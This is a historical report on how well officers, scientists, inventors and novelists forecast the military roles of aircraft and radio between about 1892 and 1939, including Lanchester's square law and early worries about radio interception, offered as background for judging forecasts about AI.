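# How accurately experts forecast the military uses of aircraft, radio, submarines and nuclear weapons, and what that suggests about AI forecasts

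## Four technologies and five questions to ask of a forecast

Between about 1890 and 1960, aircraft, radio, submarines and nuclear weapons went from speculation or early experiment to regular military use. Throughout that period, people tried to predict how these technologies would change war. Naval officers argued over whether a submarine could threaten a battleship, air staffs estimated how many people a bombing raid would kill, physicists guessed how soon other countries would have the bomb, and novelists described such things for a wider public. Many of these predictions survive in print or in archives, and enough time has passed to check them against what happened. They are one of the few long records we can compare with current forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the balance of power between states.

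### The technologies and their dates

Guglielmo Marconi applied for his first British patent on wireless telegraphy in June 1896. He showed the apparatus to the Italian navy at La Spezia in 1897, and the Royal Navy carried it aboard three warships during its summer manoeuvres in 1899. People had experimented with submarines for longer (the French navy launched a small electric one, *Gymnote*, in 1888), but the larger navies took them up around 1900. The US Navy bought the *Holland* from an American company in April 1900, and some months later Britain ordered five submarines from the shipbuilder Vickers, which built them under licence from the same company. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, and their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found evidence that neutrons could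 split uranium atoms, a process now called fission. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

The intervals differ in length, and forecasters could know more during some than others. The First World War began nearly eleven years after the Wrights' first flight, and for the last five or six of those years Europeans could watch aeroplanes fly and publish opinions on their military value. Fission went from discovery to a bomb in under seven years, mostly in secret. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that Harry Truman did not learn of the American bomb project while he was vice president, and that most of the project's workers did not know its purpose. A public prediction about atomic weapons from 1943 may therefore show only that its author was outside the project.

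### Five questions

A forecast usually contains several claims, and some may turn out right and others wrong. Suppose a naval engineer predicts in 1900 that by 1910 the navy will have unmanned torpedo boats steered by wireless from the shore, that these boats will attack any fleet blockading the country's ports, that they will sink a battleship a month, and that the enemy will have to give up the blockade. This example is invented, including the outcome described below.

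| Question | What a forecast of this kind predicts | The engineer's answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether a device will work | Wireless can steer a boat | It can |
| Timing | When the device will work, or when a given country will have it | By 1910 | The navy gets its first boats in 1916 |
| Role | The jobs the weapon or tool will do | Attacking the blockading fleet | Mostly target practice for gunners |
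| Direct effect | The immediate physical result of its use, such as ships sunk or people killed | One battleship a month | One old cruiser in two years |
| Strategic effect | The result for the course or outcome of a war, or for the balance of power between states | The enemy gives up the blockade | The enemy moves its ships away from the coast for fear of mines, and goes on stopping trade from farther out |

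The engineer was right about feasibility, off by six years on timing, and wrong about role and direct effect. A defender could cite the enemy's retreat from the coast as evidence that the engineer was right about strategic effect, but a critic could answer that the ports stayed cut off and that mines caused the retreat. Calling the whole forecast "right" or "wrong" would leave out nearly all of these details.

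If the device never works, the claims about its use are wrong too. Otherwise, being right on one question is little evidence of being right on the next. A weapon can have a strategic effect with almost no direct effect, for instance by keeping a fleet in harbour without sinking it. A forecast that makes all five claims is also less likely to be entirely right than it seems. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the ones before it were, all five will be right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

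There is some reason to expect forecasters' skill to vary between the five questions. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who looked for old technology predictions, wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* (2014) that his impression was that futurists had been fairly accurate about what would prove technically possible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. He also thought that educated opinion in general had almost always underestimated what would become possible. These were impressions, not a measured hit rate (the share of forecasts that came true), and his futurists were mostly not writing about weapons. But if he is even roughly right, an average over all five questions would mix a good record with a bad one.

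### What makes a forecast scorable

A later reader can score a forecast only if it has a date, a measurable claim and a known author. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares precise and vague predictions. One prediction, made in 1972, was that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured level that year was about 370, so the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high. Another, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988. It gave no figure for "reliable", so it could be judged true or false for any year in that range. Predictions that aircraft would "revolutionise" war have the same defect, but a prediction of tons of shipping sunk per month can be scored.

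Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. The direct effects of weapons are hard to check for similar reasons, since wartime claims of ships sunk or aircraft shot down often differ from post-war counts. Strategic effects are harder still, because judging whether a weapon shortened a war means estimating how long the war would have lasted without it.

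Two more things would help, and old forecasts seldom supply them. The first is a stated degree of confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time was overconfident if he claimed 90 percent confidence, but not if he claimed 50. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten percent. Four years later he was running a reactor. Aird argues that this may have been a minor failure or none, because things with a ten percent chance do happen one time in ten. A commenter on the essay replied that an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent still misleads everyone who hears only the word. Both points hold. Aird's concerns Fermi's judgement of the physics, and the commenter's concerns how useful his forecast was to other people.

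The other missing item is a baseline, the score a simple method would have reached on the same questions. Without one, a forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions. Muehlhauser suggests comparing experts with a poll of educated people from the same time, or with an extrapolation of the existing trend. Nobody ran such a poll for forecasts made before 1914.

How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on its author. A reader needs to know what the author had seen and whether he had a budget to defend or an invention to sell.

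### Why lists of famous wrong forecasts mislead

Much popular writing on this subject consists of quotations from experts who turned out to be embarrassingly wrong. Muehlhauser calls most arguments of this type "purely anecdotal", and he says the same of lists of forecasts that look prescient. Both are subject to selection bias, because the forecasts people remember or study are not typical of all the forecasts made.

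Aird wrote in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both used the same few cases, including Fermi's, to argue against trusting experts who dismiss a technology. He agreed with much of their conclusion but objected that finding four bad failures is almost as likely if experts are right 99 percent of the time as if they are right 1 percent of the time. If 99 percent of 1,000 recorded forecasts came true, ten still failed, and a writer looking for four failures will find them. Four forecasts drawn at random would be far more informative. All four would be failures in about 96 draws out of 100 if experts were wrong 99 percent of the time, but only about once in 100 million draws if they were right 99 percent of the time. The famous cases do show that confident experts can be badly wrong, which is enough to refute anyone who treats an expert's "impossible"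 as final.

Some of the quotations are also false. In the best known, Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office in 1899, declares that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, found that Duell's report for that year asked Congress to improve the patent system and recorded a rise in patents from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899. Sass also traced how the error spread. A 1981 collection printed the remark without a source. *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 anthology of experts' mistakes, copied it and cited the 1981 book. A 1985 advertising campaign then relied on both. Shapiro, editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, writes in *You can quote them* that the line may come from a joke in an 1899 issue of the humour magazine *Punch*. He describes spectacularly wrong predictions in general as "usually apocryphal". Lord Kelvin did express doubts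 about flight, but the often repeated sentence in which he declares heavier-than-air flying machines impossible has no known authentic source in those words, according to Today in Science History.

Other remarks are real, but later writers have cut them short. Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* includes the mathematician John von Neumann's supposed 1949 remark that computers had reached their limits. In the longer version, he adds that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in 5 years". *Time* magazine's 1966 line that remote shopping "will flop" reported the view of some sceptics, in an article that was otherwise enthusiastic about new technology. Passon, a researcher at the University of Wuppertal, found thirteen quotations in textbooks and popular science from a lecture that Kelvin gave in 1900, and every one was inaccurate in some way. Reading the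 original dated document, including the paragraphs on either side of the quotation, is an effective way to avoid such errors with military forecasts.

### Hindsight bias

Even a genuine, complete quotation can mislead a reader who knows what happened next. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff tested for it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on the campaign that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each group was given a different outcome, so the added sentence was false for three of them.

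Students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. A false report also raised the estimate. The probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them people gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave much more weight to the line about British officers learning caution after sharp setbacks than students who read that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know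 the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect in the second experiment's task, while lower-profile attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in many settings, including historical analysis. He is hardly a neutral judge, but the evidence for the general effect doesn't come only from the one vignette. The review also finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might help.

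Judging an old military forecast means asking what evidence the forecaster had at the time, and preferring documents written before the event to memoirs written after it. It also means looking for sensible people who predicted the opposite from the same evidence. A submarine officer who foresaw attacks on merchant ships looks wise now partly because the attacks happened.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

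A forecast can also change what happens. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes the familiar case, in which someone acts on a belief and the action makes it true. An air force that believes bombers will win the next war buys bombers, and so helps to confirm its own role forecast. A belief can also lead to behaviour that makes it untrue. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", though "self-defeating forecast" is a plainer name. Biggs remarks that it has attracted little study.

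Warnings of attack are the standard military example of forecasts that can prevent what they predict. The Defense Post, a defence news site, describes officials who hear that terrorists plan to strike a concert. They send more guards, and no attack comes. The tip may have been wrong, or the attackers may have seen the guards and gone home. Someone who scores the warning by its outcome alone will mark it false even if it prevented an attack.

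This is also a convenient excuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster failed to arrive can credit the precautions. Biggs tests for self-fulfilling forecasts by asking whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else, and the same test works here. Minutes may show that a government acted because of the warning, enemy papers may show that the enemy dropped a plan when it saw the defences, or another port or city may have ignored the warning and suffered for it. Without such evidence, the forecast remains unproven.

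Preparing a defence because of a forecast differs in timing from ordinary adaptation, which is whatever the other side does to reduce a weapon's effect, by technical, military, economic or social means. If a navy prepares a defence because an officer predicted heavy losses, his forecast was useful even if those losses never happen. If the navy adapts only after the losses begin, and they then fall, a forecast that they would continue was wrong because it left out the navy's response.

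Dismissing a technology can also help bring it about. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", which annoyed Leo Szilard into looking for a way to do it, and Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Aird thinks this connection makes Rutherford's error less surprising. One commenter thought it made the error worse, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery. Rutherford's remark may have affected timing by leading Szilard to the idea sooner, but it had no effect on feasibility, because the physics allowed a chain reaction either way.

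### Who counts as an expert

In this comparison, "experts" means serving officers, scientists, inventors and analysts who prepared estimates for governments. Their knowledge differed, so an inventor could judge feasibility better than an admiral, who knew more about what a fleet needed from a new device. None of the four groups had much training in judging strategic effect, which depends on politics, economics and the enemy's choices as well as on the weapon.

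This report also considers novelists, for comparison with the experts. Clarke's *Future-War Fiction* (1997) traces stories of future wars back to a six-page fantasy about the English Civil War that appeared in 1644. The genre became popular with George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), in which a German army easily invades England. SF Encyclopedia's *Future War* credits it with starting a debate that lasted until the First World War. Chesney was an army officer, and Fantastic Writers and the Great War's *Voices Prophesying War* counts "disgruntled military officers" among those who later published warnings as fiction, so the experts and novelists overlap.

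Where it does hold, novelists give a rough version of the missing baseline. If a magazine writer with no access to trials or secret papers foresaw a weapon's role as well as the naval staff did, the staff's expertise added little on that question. But the comparison makes novelists look better than they were, because they didn't have to claim that anything in their stories would happen, and they wrote so many that a determined reader can find one to match almost any later invention.

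## Published and official forecasts of military aircraft before 1918

Forecasts of military aircraft began before anyone had flown an aeroplane, and the First World War tested most of them within about fifteen years. The forecasters included a novelist, a racing pilot, an inventor of explosives, several serving officers and the minister in charge of the British army. Most agreed that armies would benefit from observing the enemy from the air. They disagreed about which type of aircraft would make this possible, how soon, and what else it would be used for.

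### Whether aeroplanes would work, and when

Two civilians published opposite forecasts in 1901. Sutherland (1901), in *Twentieth Century Inventions*, argued that anything travelling by air needs power to stay up as well as to move, and that staying up would take "immeasurably greater" power. He thought future historians would study flying machines and submarines as "misdirected ingenuity". H. G. Wells, in *Anticipations*, expected a successful aeroplane long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950", and thought armies would adopt it at once. Zenko, in *Predicting Future War*, counts this among Wells's best predictions. Wells was right about feasibility and Sutherland was wrong. Wells's timing was correct but loose, since any first flight in the next 48 years would have fitted his forecast, and the Wrights flew after two. Muehlhauser's impression was that futurists expect things too soon,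 but Wells, if anything, expected the aeroplane too late.

British officials knew of the Wrights' results only at second hand. *Military Aviation in Britain pre 1909*, a local-history page, reports that in 1907 the brothers offered the War Office fifty aeroplanes at £2,000 each. The War Office refused to deal with any aeroplane manufacturer, and the Admiralty replied that the machines "would not be of any practical use to the Naval service".

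In 1908 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on military policy, appointed a sub-committee on aerial navigation. According to the Fleet Air Arm Officers' Association's *On this day 7 May 1909* (2013), it looked at captive balloons, kites, aeroplanes and dirigibles (steerable airships), both rigid ones built on a frame and non-rigid ones kept in shape by gas pressure. The secret report of 28 January 1909 recommended £35,000 for a rigid naval airship and £10,000 for the army's work on navigable balloons. It also advised the army to stop its own aeroplane experiments and take advantage of private ones. Wilbur Wright had by then flown nonstop for a couple of hours at Le Mans, as Grahame-White and Harper recall in *The Aeroplane in War* (1912).

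Richard Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, defended this policy in the House of Commons on 2 August 1909, eight days after Louis Blériot flew the Channel. *Birth of British Military Aviation*, a collection of documents in a Royal Air Force journal, reprints the speech. Haldane told members that the army would "not be one bit further on" with 200 of the best existing aeroplanes. He said the machines flew too low to scout safely and pilots could not control them well enough. But he expected the aeroplane to achieve great things "at some time hereafter".

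This was a fair description of the aeroplanes of 1909, which could barely cope with wind, but it misjudged how long their defects would last. In February 1912 Haldane himself, as chairman of a new inquiry, approved a plan for a flying corps with seven aeroplane squadrons. He had corrected the forecast in two and a half years, but by late 1911 the French army already had more than 200 aeroplanes and Britain had very few.

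### The remarks attributed to Nicholson, Foch and Haig

Popular histories usually cite three quotations, rather than these documents, to show that officials underestimated aircraft. Faulkner's *The Genesis of Air Power, 1909* quotes General Sir William Nicholson, head of the British general staff, as saying in 1908 that the military advantages of aircraft would be "none at all", but gives no source. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, supposedly called flying good sport but worthless to an army. Douglas Haig supposedly told officers that only cavalry could reconnoitre.

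The Haig remark seems to come from the memoirs of Frederick Sykes, who commanded the army's part of the Royal Flying Corps before the war. Sykes published them in 1942, nearly thirty years after the supposed remark, when readers knew how useful air scouting had been. Popular versions often date the remark to 1914, which would be odd because Haig had commanded one side in the 1912 army manoeuvres, where the other side's airmen found his troops. Writers date Foch's remark to 1910 or 1911, usually without citing a document from those years.

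A contemporary record of any of the three quotations may exist, so it would be wrong to call them invented. But without a dated text, nobody can tell what the speaker was asked, which aircraft he meant or whether he was talking about the present or the future. The 1909 report and Haldane's speech are better evidence of official doubt, and they are more moderate than the quotations.

### Airships against aeroplanes

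The 1909 inquiry correctly predicted that aircraft would scout, but it expected airships to do most of the scouting. That expectation was defensible. *The War in the Air* (Raleigh, 1922), the British official history, lists the advantages naval enthusiasts saw in airships: they could stay up longer than aeroplanes, hover, lift more weight, carry wireless easily and give observers comfortable quarters.

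The navy's first attempt at an airship, a 512-foot rigid built by Vickers and popularly known as *Mayfly*, was too heavy and never flew. It broke its back on 24 September 1911 as handlers took it out of its shed. The Admiralty gave up its airship experiments in January 1912. It resumed them in September, after Captain Murray Sueter and the engineer Mervyn O'Gorman had visited Germany and reported thirty airships available there. A government technical sub-committee concluded from their report that in good weather one airship could do the work of many scouting cruisers. It added that large airships could carry enough bombs to destroy dock gates and magazines. Minutes of the Committee of Imperial Defence refer to a statement by Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson criticising the airship report.

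The engineer F. W. Lanchester took the other side in articles he began publishing in September 1914, collected in *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916). By his figures, an airship could reach about 50 miles an hour and an aeroplane well over 100. The airship could stay up for 48 hours against the aeroplane's 24, but a large Zeppelin sometimes needed 300 men to handle it on the ground, and enemy aircraft could see its shed from twenty miles away. He also expected the difference in speed to grow, because an airship's air resistance rises roughly with the square of its speed, while part of an aeroplane's resistance stays about constant. Every improvement in power for a given engine weight would therefore help the aeroplane more.

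Lanchester concluded that airships could not survive against aeroplanes. Airships proved vulnerable over land almost at once, when ground fire brought down three of the German army's Zeppelins in August 1914. His forecast took longer to come true over Britain than he expected. He thought a pilot willing to ram could already destroy any Zeppelin, but British pilots didn't shoot one down over Britain until September 1916, when they had explosive and incendiary bullets.

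Supporters of airships had a better case at sea. Raleigh credits small British airships with good service escorting convoys and looking for submarines. The Zeppelins' record as naval scouts was mixed. In August 1916 one Zeppelin mistook British light forces for battleships, and the German fleet turned to chase them. The British had no large rigid airship at Jutland, so the British version of the 1909 forecast was never properly tested.

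Lanchester had five more years of evidence than the 1909 inquiry, so a direct comparison is unfair. But he also used a better method. He asked how each machine would change as engines improved, while the inquiry ranked the machines mainly by what they could do at the time.

### Scouting and directing artillery

Almost everyone who took aircraft seriously predicted that they would be used for scouting. Grahame-White and Harper wrote that aeroplanes could do in an hour the reconnaissance that took cavalry a day, and could already fly on at least 80 percent of days. They compared a general without aeroplanes to a blindfolded man in a fight. French officers had reached similar conclusions by experiment. Raleigh says they treated scouting and the control of artillery fire as the main uses of aircraft from the start, and were practising both by 1911.

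Predicting either role took little imagination, because balloons had already performed both. *Aircraft in War* (Bruce, 1914) describes how observers in captive balloons found Boer guns and corrected British artillery fire at Ladysmith during the South African War. A forecaster who predicted only that aeroplanes would do what balloons did, but over a wider area, would have named probably the two most important roles of aircraft in 1914–18. Few of the famous forecasters did much better on these roles.

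Aerial scouting was useful within three weeks of Britain's entry into the war. Airmen reported on the German columns during the retreat from Mons and saw General von Kluck's army change direction before the battle of the Marne. Sir John French, the British commander, wrote on 7 September 1914 that their information had been "of inestimable value". A commander's praise for his own men is weak evidence, and the Allies also learned of von Kluck's turn from other sources, including a map taken from a German officer. Still, the British had only four squadrons in France, and it is hard to think of another force of that size that gave headquarters so much information.

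The same weeks also bear on a dispute over how many aircraft an army needed. Lanchester argued that Germany's 500 or so aircraft were a negligible force, since 500 cavalrymen would have been useless to an army that size. Bruce objected that one observer in a balloon had saved the army at Spion Kop, a strange example because the British attacked the hill anyway and lost heavily. Major-General Sir David Henderson, who directed British military aeronautics, also rejected the cavalry comparison in his preface to Lanchester's book. Bruce was right in principle about scouting, because a single report can change a general's plan. Lanchester's demand for thousands of machines made more sense for jobs that had to be done all day along the whole front.

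Lanchester described press reports of German aeroplanes directing artillery by turning sharply over a target, dropping a smoke bomb or showing a light. He worked out that gunners who knew an aeroplane's wingspan could find the range by measuring how wide it looked. For example, if wings 36 feet across cover half an inch of a ruler held 20 inches from the eye, the aeroplane is 1,440 feet away. He thought the error at one mile would be about 40 yards with a small telescope. Radio soon gave airmen a better way to send corrections. By the middle of the war, guns regularly fired at targets that only an airman could see, and artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front.

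Forecasters overestimated the strategic effect of aerial scouting. Grahame-White and Harper thought commanders would be like players at a chessboard, with "nothing" concealed from them. Talbot, who wrote about aircraft during the war, thought aircraft had removed half the terror of a surprise attack. Armies adapted by moving at night and hiding guns under netting, and surprise attacks still succeeded in catching the enemy unprepared, as the British did at Cambrai in 1917 and the Germans did in March 1918.

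### Fighting for command of the air

Captain Bertram Dickson, an army pilot, wrote to a British government sub-committee in the winter of 1911–12 that both sides in a European war would have large numbers of aeroplanes. Each side would use them to gather information while trying to hide its own movements from the other's, and this would lead to armed aeroplanes fighting for "the supremacy of the air". Sueter told the same sub-committee that Britain would be forced to seek command of the air.

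Others had predicted air combat earlier. In 1901 Wells imagined airships ramming one another, and he thought the side that lost in the air would then fight blind. Zenko also praises him for foreseeing parachutes, although most aeroplane crews flew without them until German pilots began to receive them in 1918. According to Sunday Magazine's *Hudson Maxim On "A Coming War Of Aeroplanes"*, the American inventor Hudson Maxim predicted in June 1910 that aircraft would fight in the next great war with "new and strange guns", and he expected flying to be as safe as motoring "very soon".

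Dickson's forecast is the most useful of these because he correctly predicted why aircraft would fight. Few aircraft carried effective weapons in August 1914, and the first fights were improvised attempts to drive off scouts. By 1915 both sides had aeroplanes designed to shoot others down. Air fighting mattered mainly because it decided who could photograph trenches and direct artillery fire.

Dickson was much less accurate about the strategic effect of aircraft. He expected the side that lost the air battle to be at such a disadvantage that the war would end sooner, with fewer casualties on both sides. Grahame-White and Harper thought the next war would begin with a battle thousands of feet up. Neither forecast came true. Control of the air changed hands several times on the Western Front, usually when one side introduced a better fighter, but the ground war continued.

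### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester tried to calculate the advantage of numbers. Suppose Blue has *b* aircraft and Red has *r*, and every aircraft can fire at any enemy. Blue's rate of loss then depends on how many Reds are shooting, and Red's on how many Blues:

db/dt = −c·r

dr/dt = −k·b

Here *c* is the rate at which one Red aircraft destroys Blues, and *k* is the rate at which one Blue destroys Reds. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that does not change during the fight:

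k·b² − c·r² = constant

A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its machines multiplied by the square of their number. If ten Blue machines fight eight equally good Red machines until all the Reds are lost, Blue has √(100 − 64) = 6 left. In a series of one-against-one duels, Blue would lose on average one machine for each Red and finish with two. If the eight Reds arrive in two successive groups of four, Blue finishes with about eight, because √(100 − 16 − 16) ≈ 8.2. This is the mathematical argument for keeping a force together. The rule also means that a side outnumbered two to one needs machines four times as effective to match its opponent.

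Lanchester's square law depends on aimed fire. He showed that if both sides fire into an area without picking out individual targets, strength is proportional to numbers rather than to their square. He thought air fighting would follow the square law because an air gunner aims at one machine. Henderson called the law "a most valuable contribution to the art of war", but The Spectator (1916) said commanders had followed the principle since Philip of Macedon.

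Air fighting between 1914 and 1918 fit Lanchester's law only loosely. Both sides moved from lone patrols to formations, as he had recommended, but formations also let inexperienced pilots guard one another, so their spread doesn't confirm the law. The battle of Arras in April 1917 shows that numerical strength could be a poor guide to losses. The British had about 365 aircraft there and the Germans perhaps 80 fighters, yet the British lost about 245 aircraft that month and the Germans about 66.

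The law can account for better German aircraft, but the larger problem is its assumption that all the aircraft are in the same fight. About two-thirds of the British aircraft were taking photographs, bombing or directing artillery fire. German pilots could attack them a few at a time and avoid a fight when the odds were bad. Testing the law would require the numbers and true losses on both sides in many separate fights, and pilots' claims of victories are too unreliable to provide these figures.

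### Attacking troops, bombing cities and carrying soldiers

Lanchester gave the most detailed forecast of attacks on troops. In September 1914 he proposed armoured aeroplanes that would fly very low along a line of infantry and fire machine-guns into it. He assumed one man lying down in every 100 square feet, each presenting a target of 5 square feet, so one bullet in twenty would hit and a 47-round magazine would disable about two men. He accepted that the attackers would suffer serious losses. He also predicted chaos if squadrons caught an army retreating along a crowded road.

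This was close to what happened, although it took three years. Germany introduced an armoured ground-attack aeroplane in 1917, and low-flying British squadrons lost heavily at Cambrai that November. In September 1918, British and Australian airmen caught an Ottoman column in a narrow valley in Palestine, and the survivors abandoned most of their guns and transport. Such attacks could ruin a force already in retreat but rarely decided a battle between entrenched armies.

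Strategic bombing, meaning air attack on a country's cities, industry or population instead of its forces in the field, appealed more to people writing for the public. Wells (1908), in *The War in the Air*, imagined a German airship fleet setting New York on fire and the first air battle taking place above the flames. Grahame-White and Harper expected squadrons of aeroplanes to drop tons of bombs on a single place. British officials took the danger seriously but admitted they could not measure it by experiment because they had no large airship. Lanchester dismissed bombing by airship as "an entire misuse" that could never decide a campaign.

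Lanchester was closer to the truth about direct effect. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war, fewer than died on many single days in France. The raids had a larger strategic effect, because Britain kept guns and fighters at home and public anger helped bring about a separate air force in 1918. But they did not change the outcome of the war or, as far as anyone can show, its length.

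Wells later claimed more for *The War in the Air* than this record supports. In a 1921 preface, he described the novel's thesis as the idea that air war is more destructive and less decisive, so that war ends in social collapse instead of victory, and he thought events had strengthened it. But the war of 1914–18 had fronts and a winner. He had also predicted nearly the opposite in *Anticipations*, where the side that won the air went on to certain victory, so his forecasts can be cited for either outcome. In an earlier preface to the novel, he admitted that it was "weak on anti-aircraft guns". This weakness matters because it meant the novel left out much of the defenders' adaptation.

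The clearest error was the forecast that aircraft would carry soldiers. Grahame-White and Harper wrote in 1912 that aeroplanes would "soon" be able to rush reinforcements to an emergency. During the war aircraft landed secret agents and dropped some supplies, but they moved no significant number of troops. Officials at the 1909 inquiry had judged a large airship invasion of Britain unlikely for many years, and they were right on this point.

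| Role | Who foresaw it | Who denied or doubted it | How much it mattered in 1914–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Nearly all, with French officers among the first to practise it | Haldane, for the aeroplanes of 1909 | Very much, from August 1914 |
| Directing artillery | Wells (from balloons), French officers, Lanchester | No clear denial in these sources | Very much, every day of trench warfare |
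| Air fighting | Wells, Maxim, Dickson, Grahame-White and Harper | No clear denial in these sources | Much, because it protected or stopped scouting and artillery work |
| Attacking troops | Wells in outline, Lanchester in detail | No clear denial in these sources | Locally, mostly from 1917 |
| Bombing cities | Wells, Grahame-White and Harper | Lanchester, for airships | Few deaths by the war's standards, some diversion of defences |
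| Carrying soldiers | Grahame-White and Harper | The 1909 inquiry, for a mass invasion by airship | Almost none |

### Officers and outsiders

Military officers made some of the best forecasts in the table, contrary to the usual story that outsiders foresaw what generals missed. By 1911, French officers had identified scouting and artillery direction as uses for aircraft and were training for them. Dickson, who explained air fighting best, was also an officer. Sutherland, an outsider, was wrong even about feasibility. Outsiders did best on attacks against troops, where Lanchester went well beyond anything in the official papers. But Lanchester was hardly an ordinary civilian, since he had designed aeroplanes on paper in the 1890s and sat on the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics.

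Practical experience seems to have mattered more than rank. Dickson had flown in army manoeuvres, and the French had tried their methods with real batteries, while the British inquiry of 1908–09 had little practical experience of its own. But experienced forecasters could still be too optimistic. Grahame-White flew as well as anyone in Britain, yet he and Harper expected developments too soon. Their optimism is unsurprising, since Grahame-White also ran an aviation business and the two men asked in the same preface for more government spending and more encouragement for manufacturers.

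This comparison also suffers from selection bias. Dickson's memorandum is well known partly because Raleigh, writing after the war, quoted it as a clear statement of what had come true. Dozens of other officers gave opinions before 1914, and nobody has drawn a random sample of those opinions. There is enough evidence to reject the claim that officers as a group failed to see what aircraft were for, but too little to say which group was right more often.

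## Published and official forecasts of military radio, 1892–1939

Hardly anyone who saw a working radio set before 1900 doubted that ships would use it to send messages. Forecasters predicted this use better than they predicted most uses of aircraft. But anyone within range could receive a radio message, including the enemy, and interception came to matter almost as much as communication. Early forecasters knew that messages could be intercepted, but most expected better tuning to solve the problem.

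### Crookes and the want of secrecy

In February 1892, nobody could send a radio signal more than a few hundred yards. That month, *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, by the British chemist and physicist William Crookes, described friends exchanging Morse messages without wires, through walls and London fog. Inventors still needed simple ways to generate waves of any chosen length, receivers that could be tuned to particular wavelengths, and a way to send the waves in one direction. Crookes thought news of success might come "any day". The same article urged electricians to try to control the weather. Marconi applied for his patent four years later, so Crookes was right about the feasibility of radio and reasonably close on timing. He had an advantage because he had helped years earlier with experiments that sent messages from one part of a house to another.

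Crookes expected objections to the "want of secrecy". If two friends were a mile apart, anyone within a mile of the sender could receive the message. He suggested a beam for fixed stations and an agreed wavelength for people on the move. A receiver tuned to a 50-yard wavelength might respond only to waves between 45 and 55 yards long. An eavesdropper would then have to search millions of wavelengths, and Crookes thought even the most curious would give up. He added that putting the message in code would remove any remaining risk.

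Crookes's own figures suggest that eavesdropping would be easier than he claimed. If each setting covers a band proportionally as wide as 45 to 55 yards, so that its longest wave is 1.22 times its shortest, fewer than eighty settings would cover wavelengths from 3 feet to 3,000 miles. A patient neighbour could try them all in an evening. Crookes was also thinking of idly curious listeners, whereas a navy at war could pay people to listen day and night.

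### Why everyone in range could hear a spark transmitter

The first radio transmitters made waves with an electric spark. When the operator pressed the key, charge built up on the aerial and jumped across a gap. Current then surged up and down the aerial, dying away after a few swings until the next spark restarted it. An upright wire radiates about equally in every compass direction, so when a ship signalled another to the north, ships to the south could receive the signal too.

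Such short bursts also spread across many frequencies, much as a handclap has no clear note. As a rough rule, the width of the band in cycles per second is one divided by the length of the burst in seconds. A burst at a million cycles per second that dies away in five swings lasts five millionths of a second, so it covers about 200,000 cycles per second, a fifth of its main frequency. Receivers were no more selective, since most used a coherer, a tube of metal filings that began to conduct when a strong enough wave of any frequency arrived.

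Later transmitters produced steady waves that fitted into narrower bands, so more stations could transmit at once without disrupting each other's messages. This removed much of the interference but did little to prevent interception, because an enemy could tune to the same frequency. The historian Priya Satia (2010) notes that directional transmission wasn't really possible until short waves came into use in the 1920s. Even then, a beam was of little use to an admiral unless he knew exactly where his ships were.

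### Naval proposals and trials, 1896–1900

Elizabeth Bruton's *Beyond Marconi* (2012) describes Marconi's first offer to the British War Office, a letter of 20 May 1896 proposing to control a small boat or torpedo by wireless. Major Penrose, a torpedo specialist in the Royal Engineers, found the control system crude, but within weeks he recommended that electrical experts examine Marconi's telegraph, which proved more useful to the military.

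Captain Henry Jackson, who commanded the Royal Navy's torpedo school *Defiance*, had been building his own wireless set since 1895. He wanted ships to be able to tell friendly torpedo boats from hostile ones. In 1896, according to Sondhaus (2014) in *Preparing for war*, he told Marconi that the apparatus would be useful to the navy if it could signal over three miles. That September he also reported that wireless had no possible market except at sea. This forecast held for nearly twenty years, until aircraft began to carry sets, and broadcasting later proved it badly wrong.

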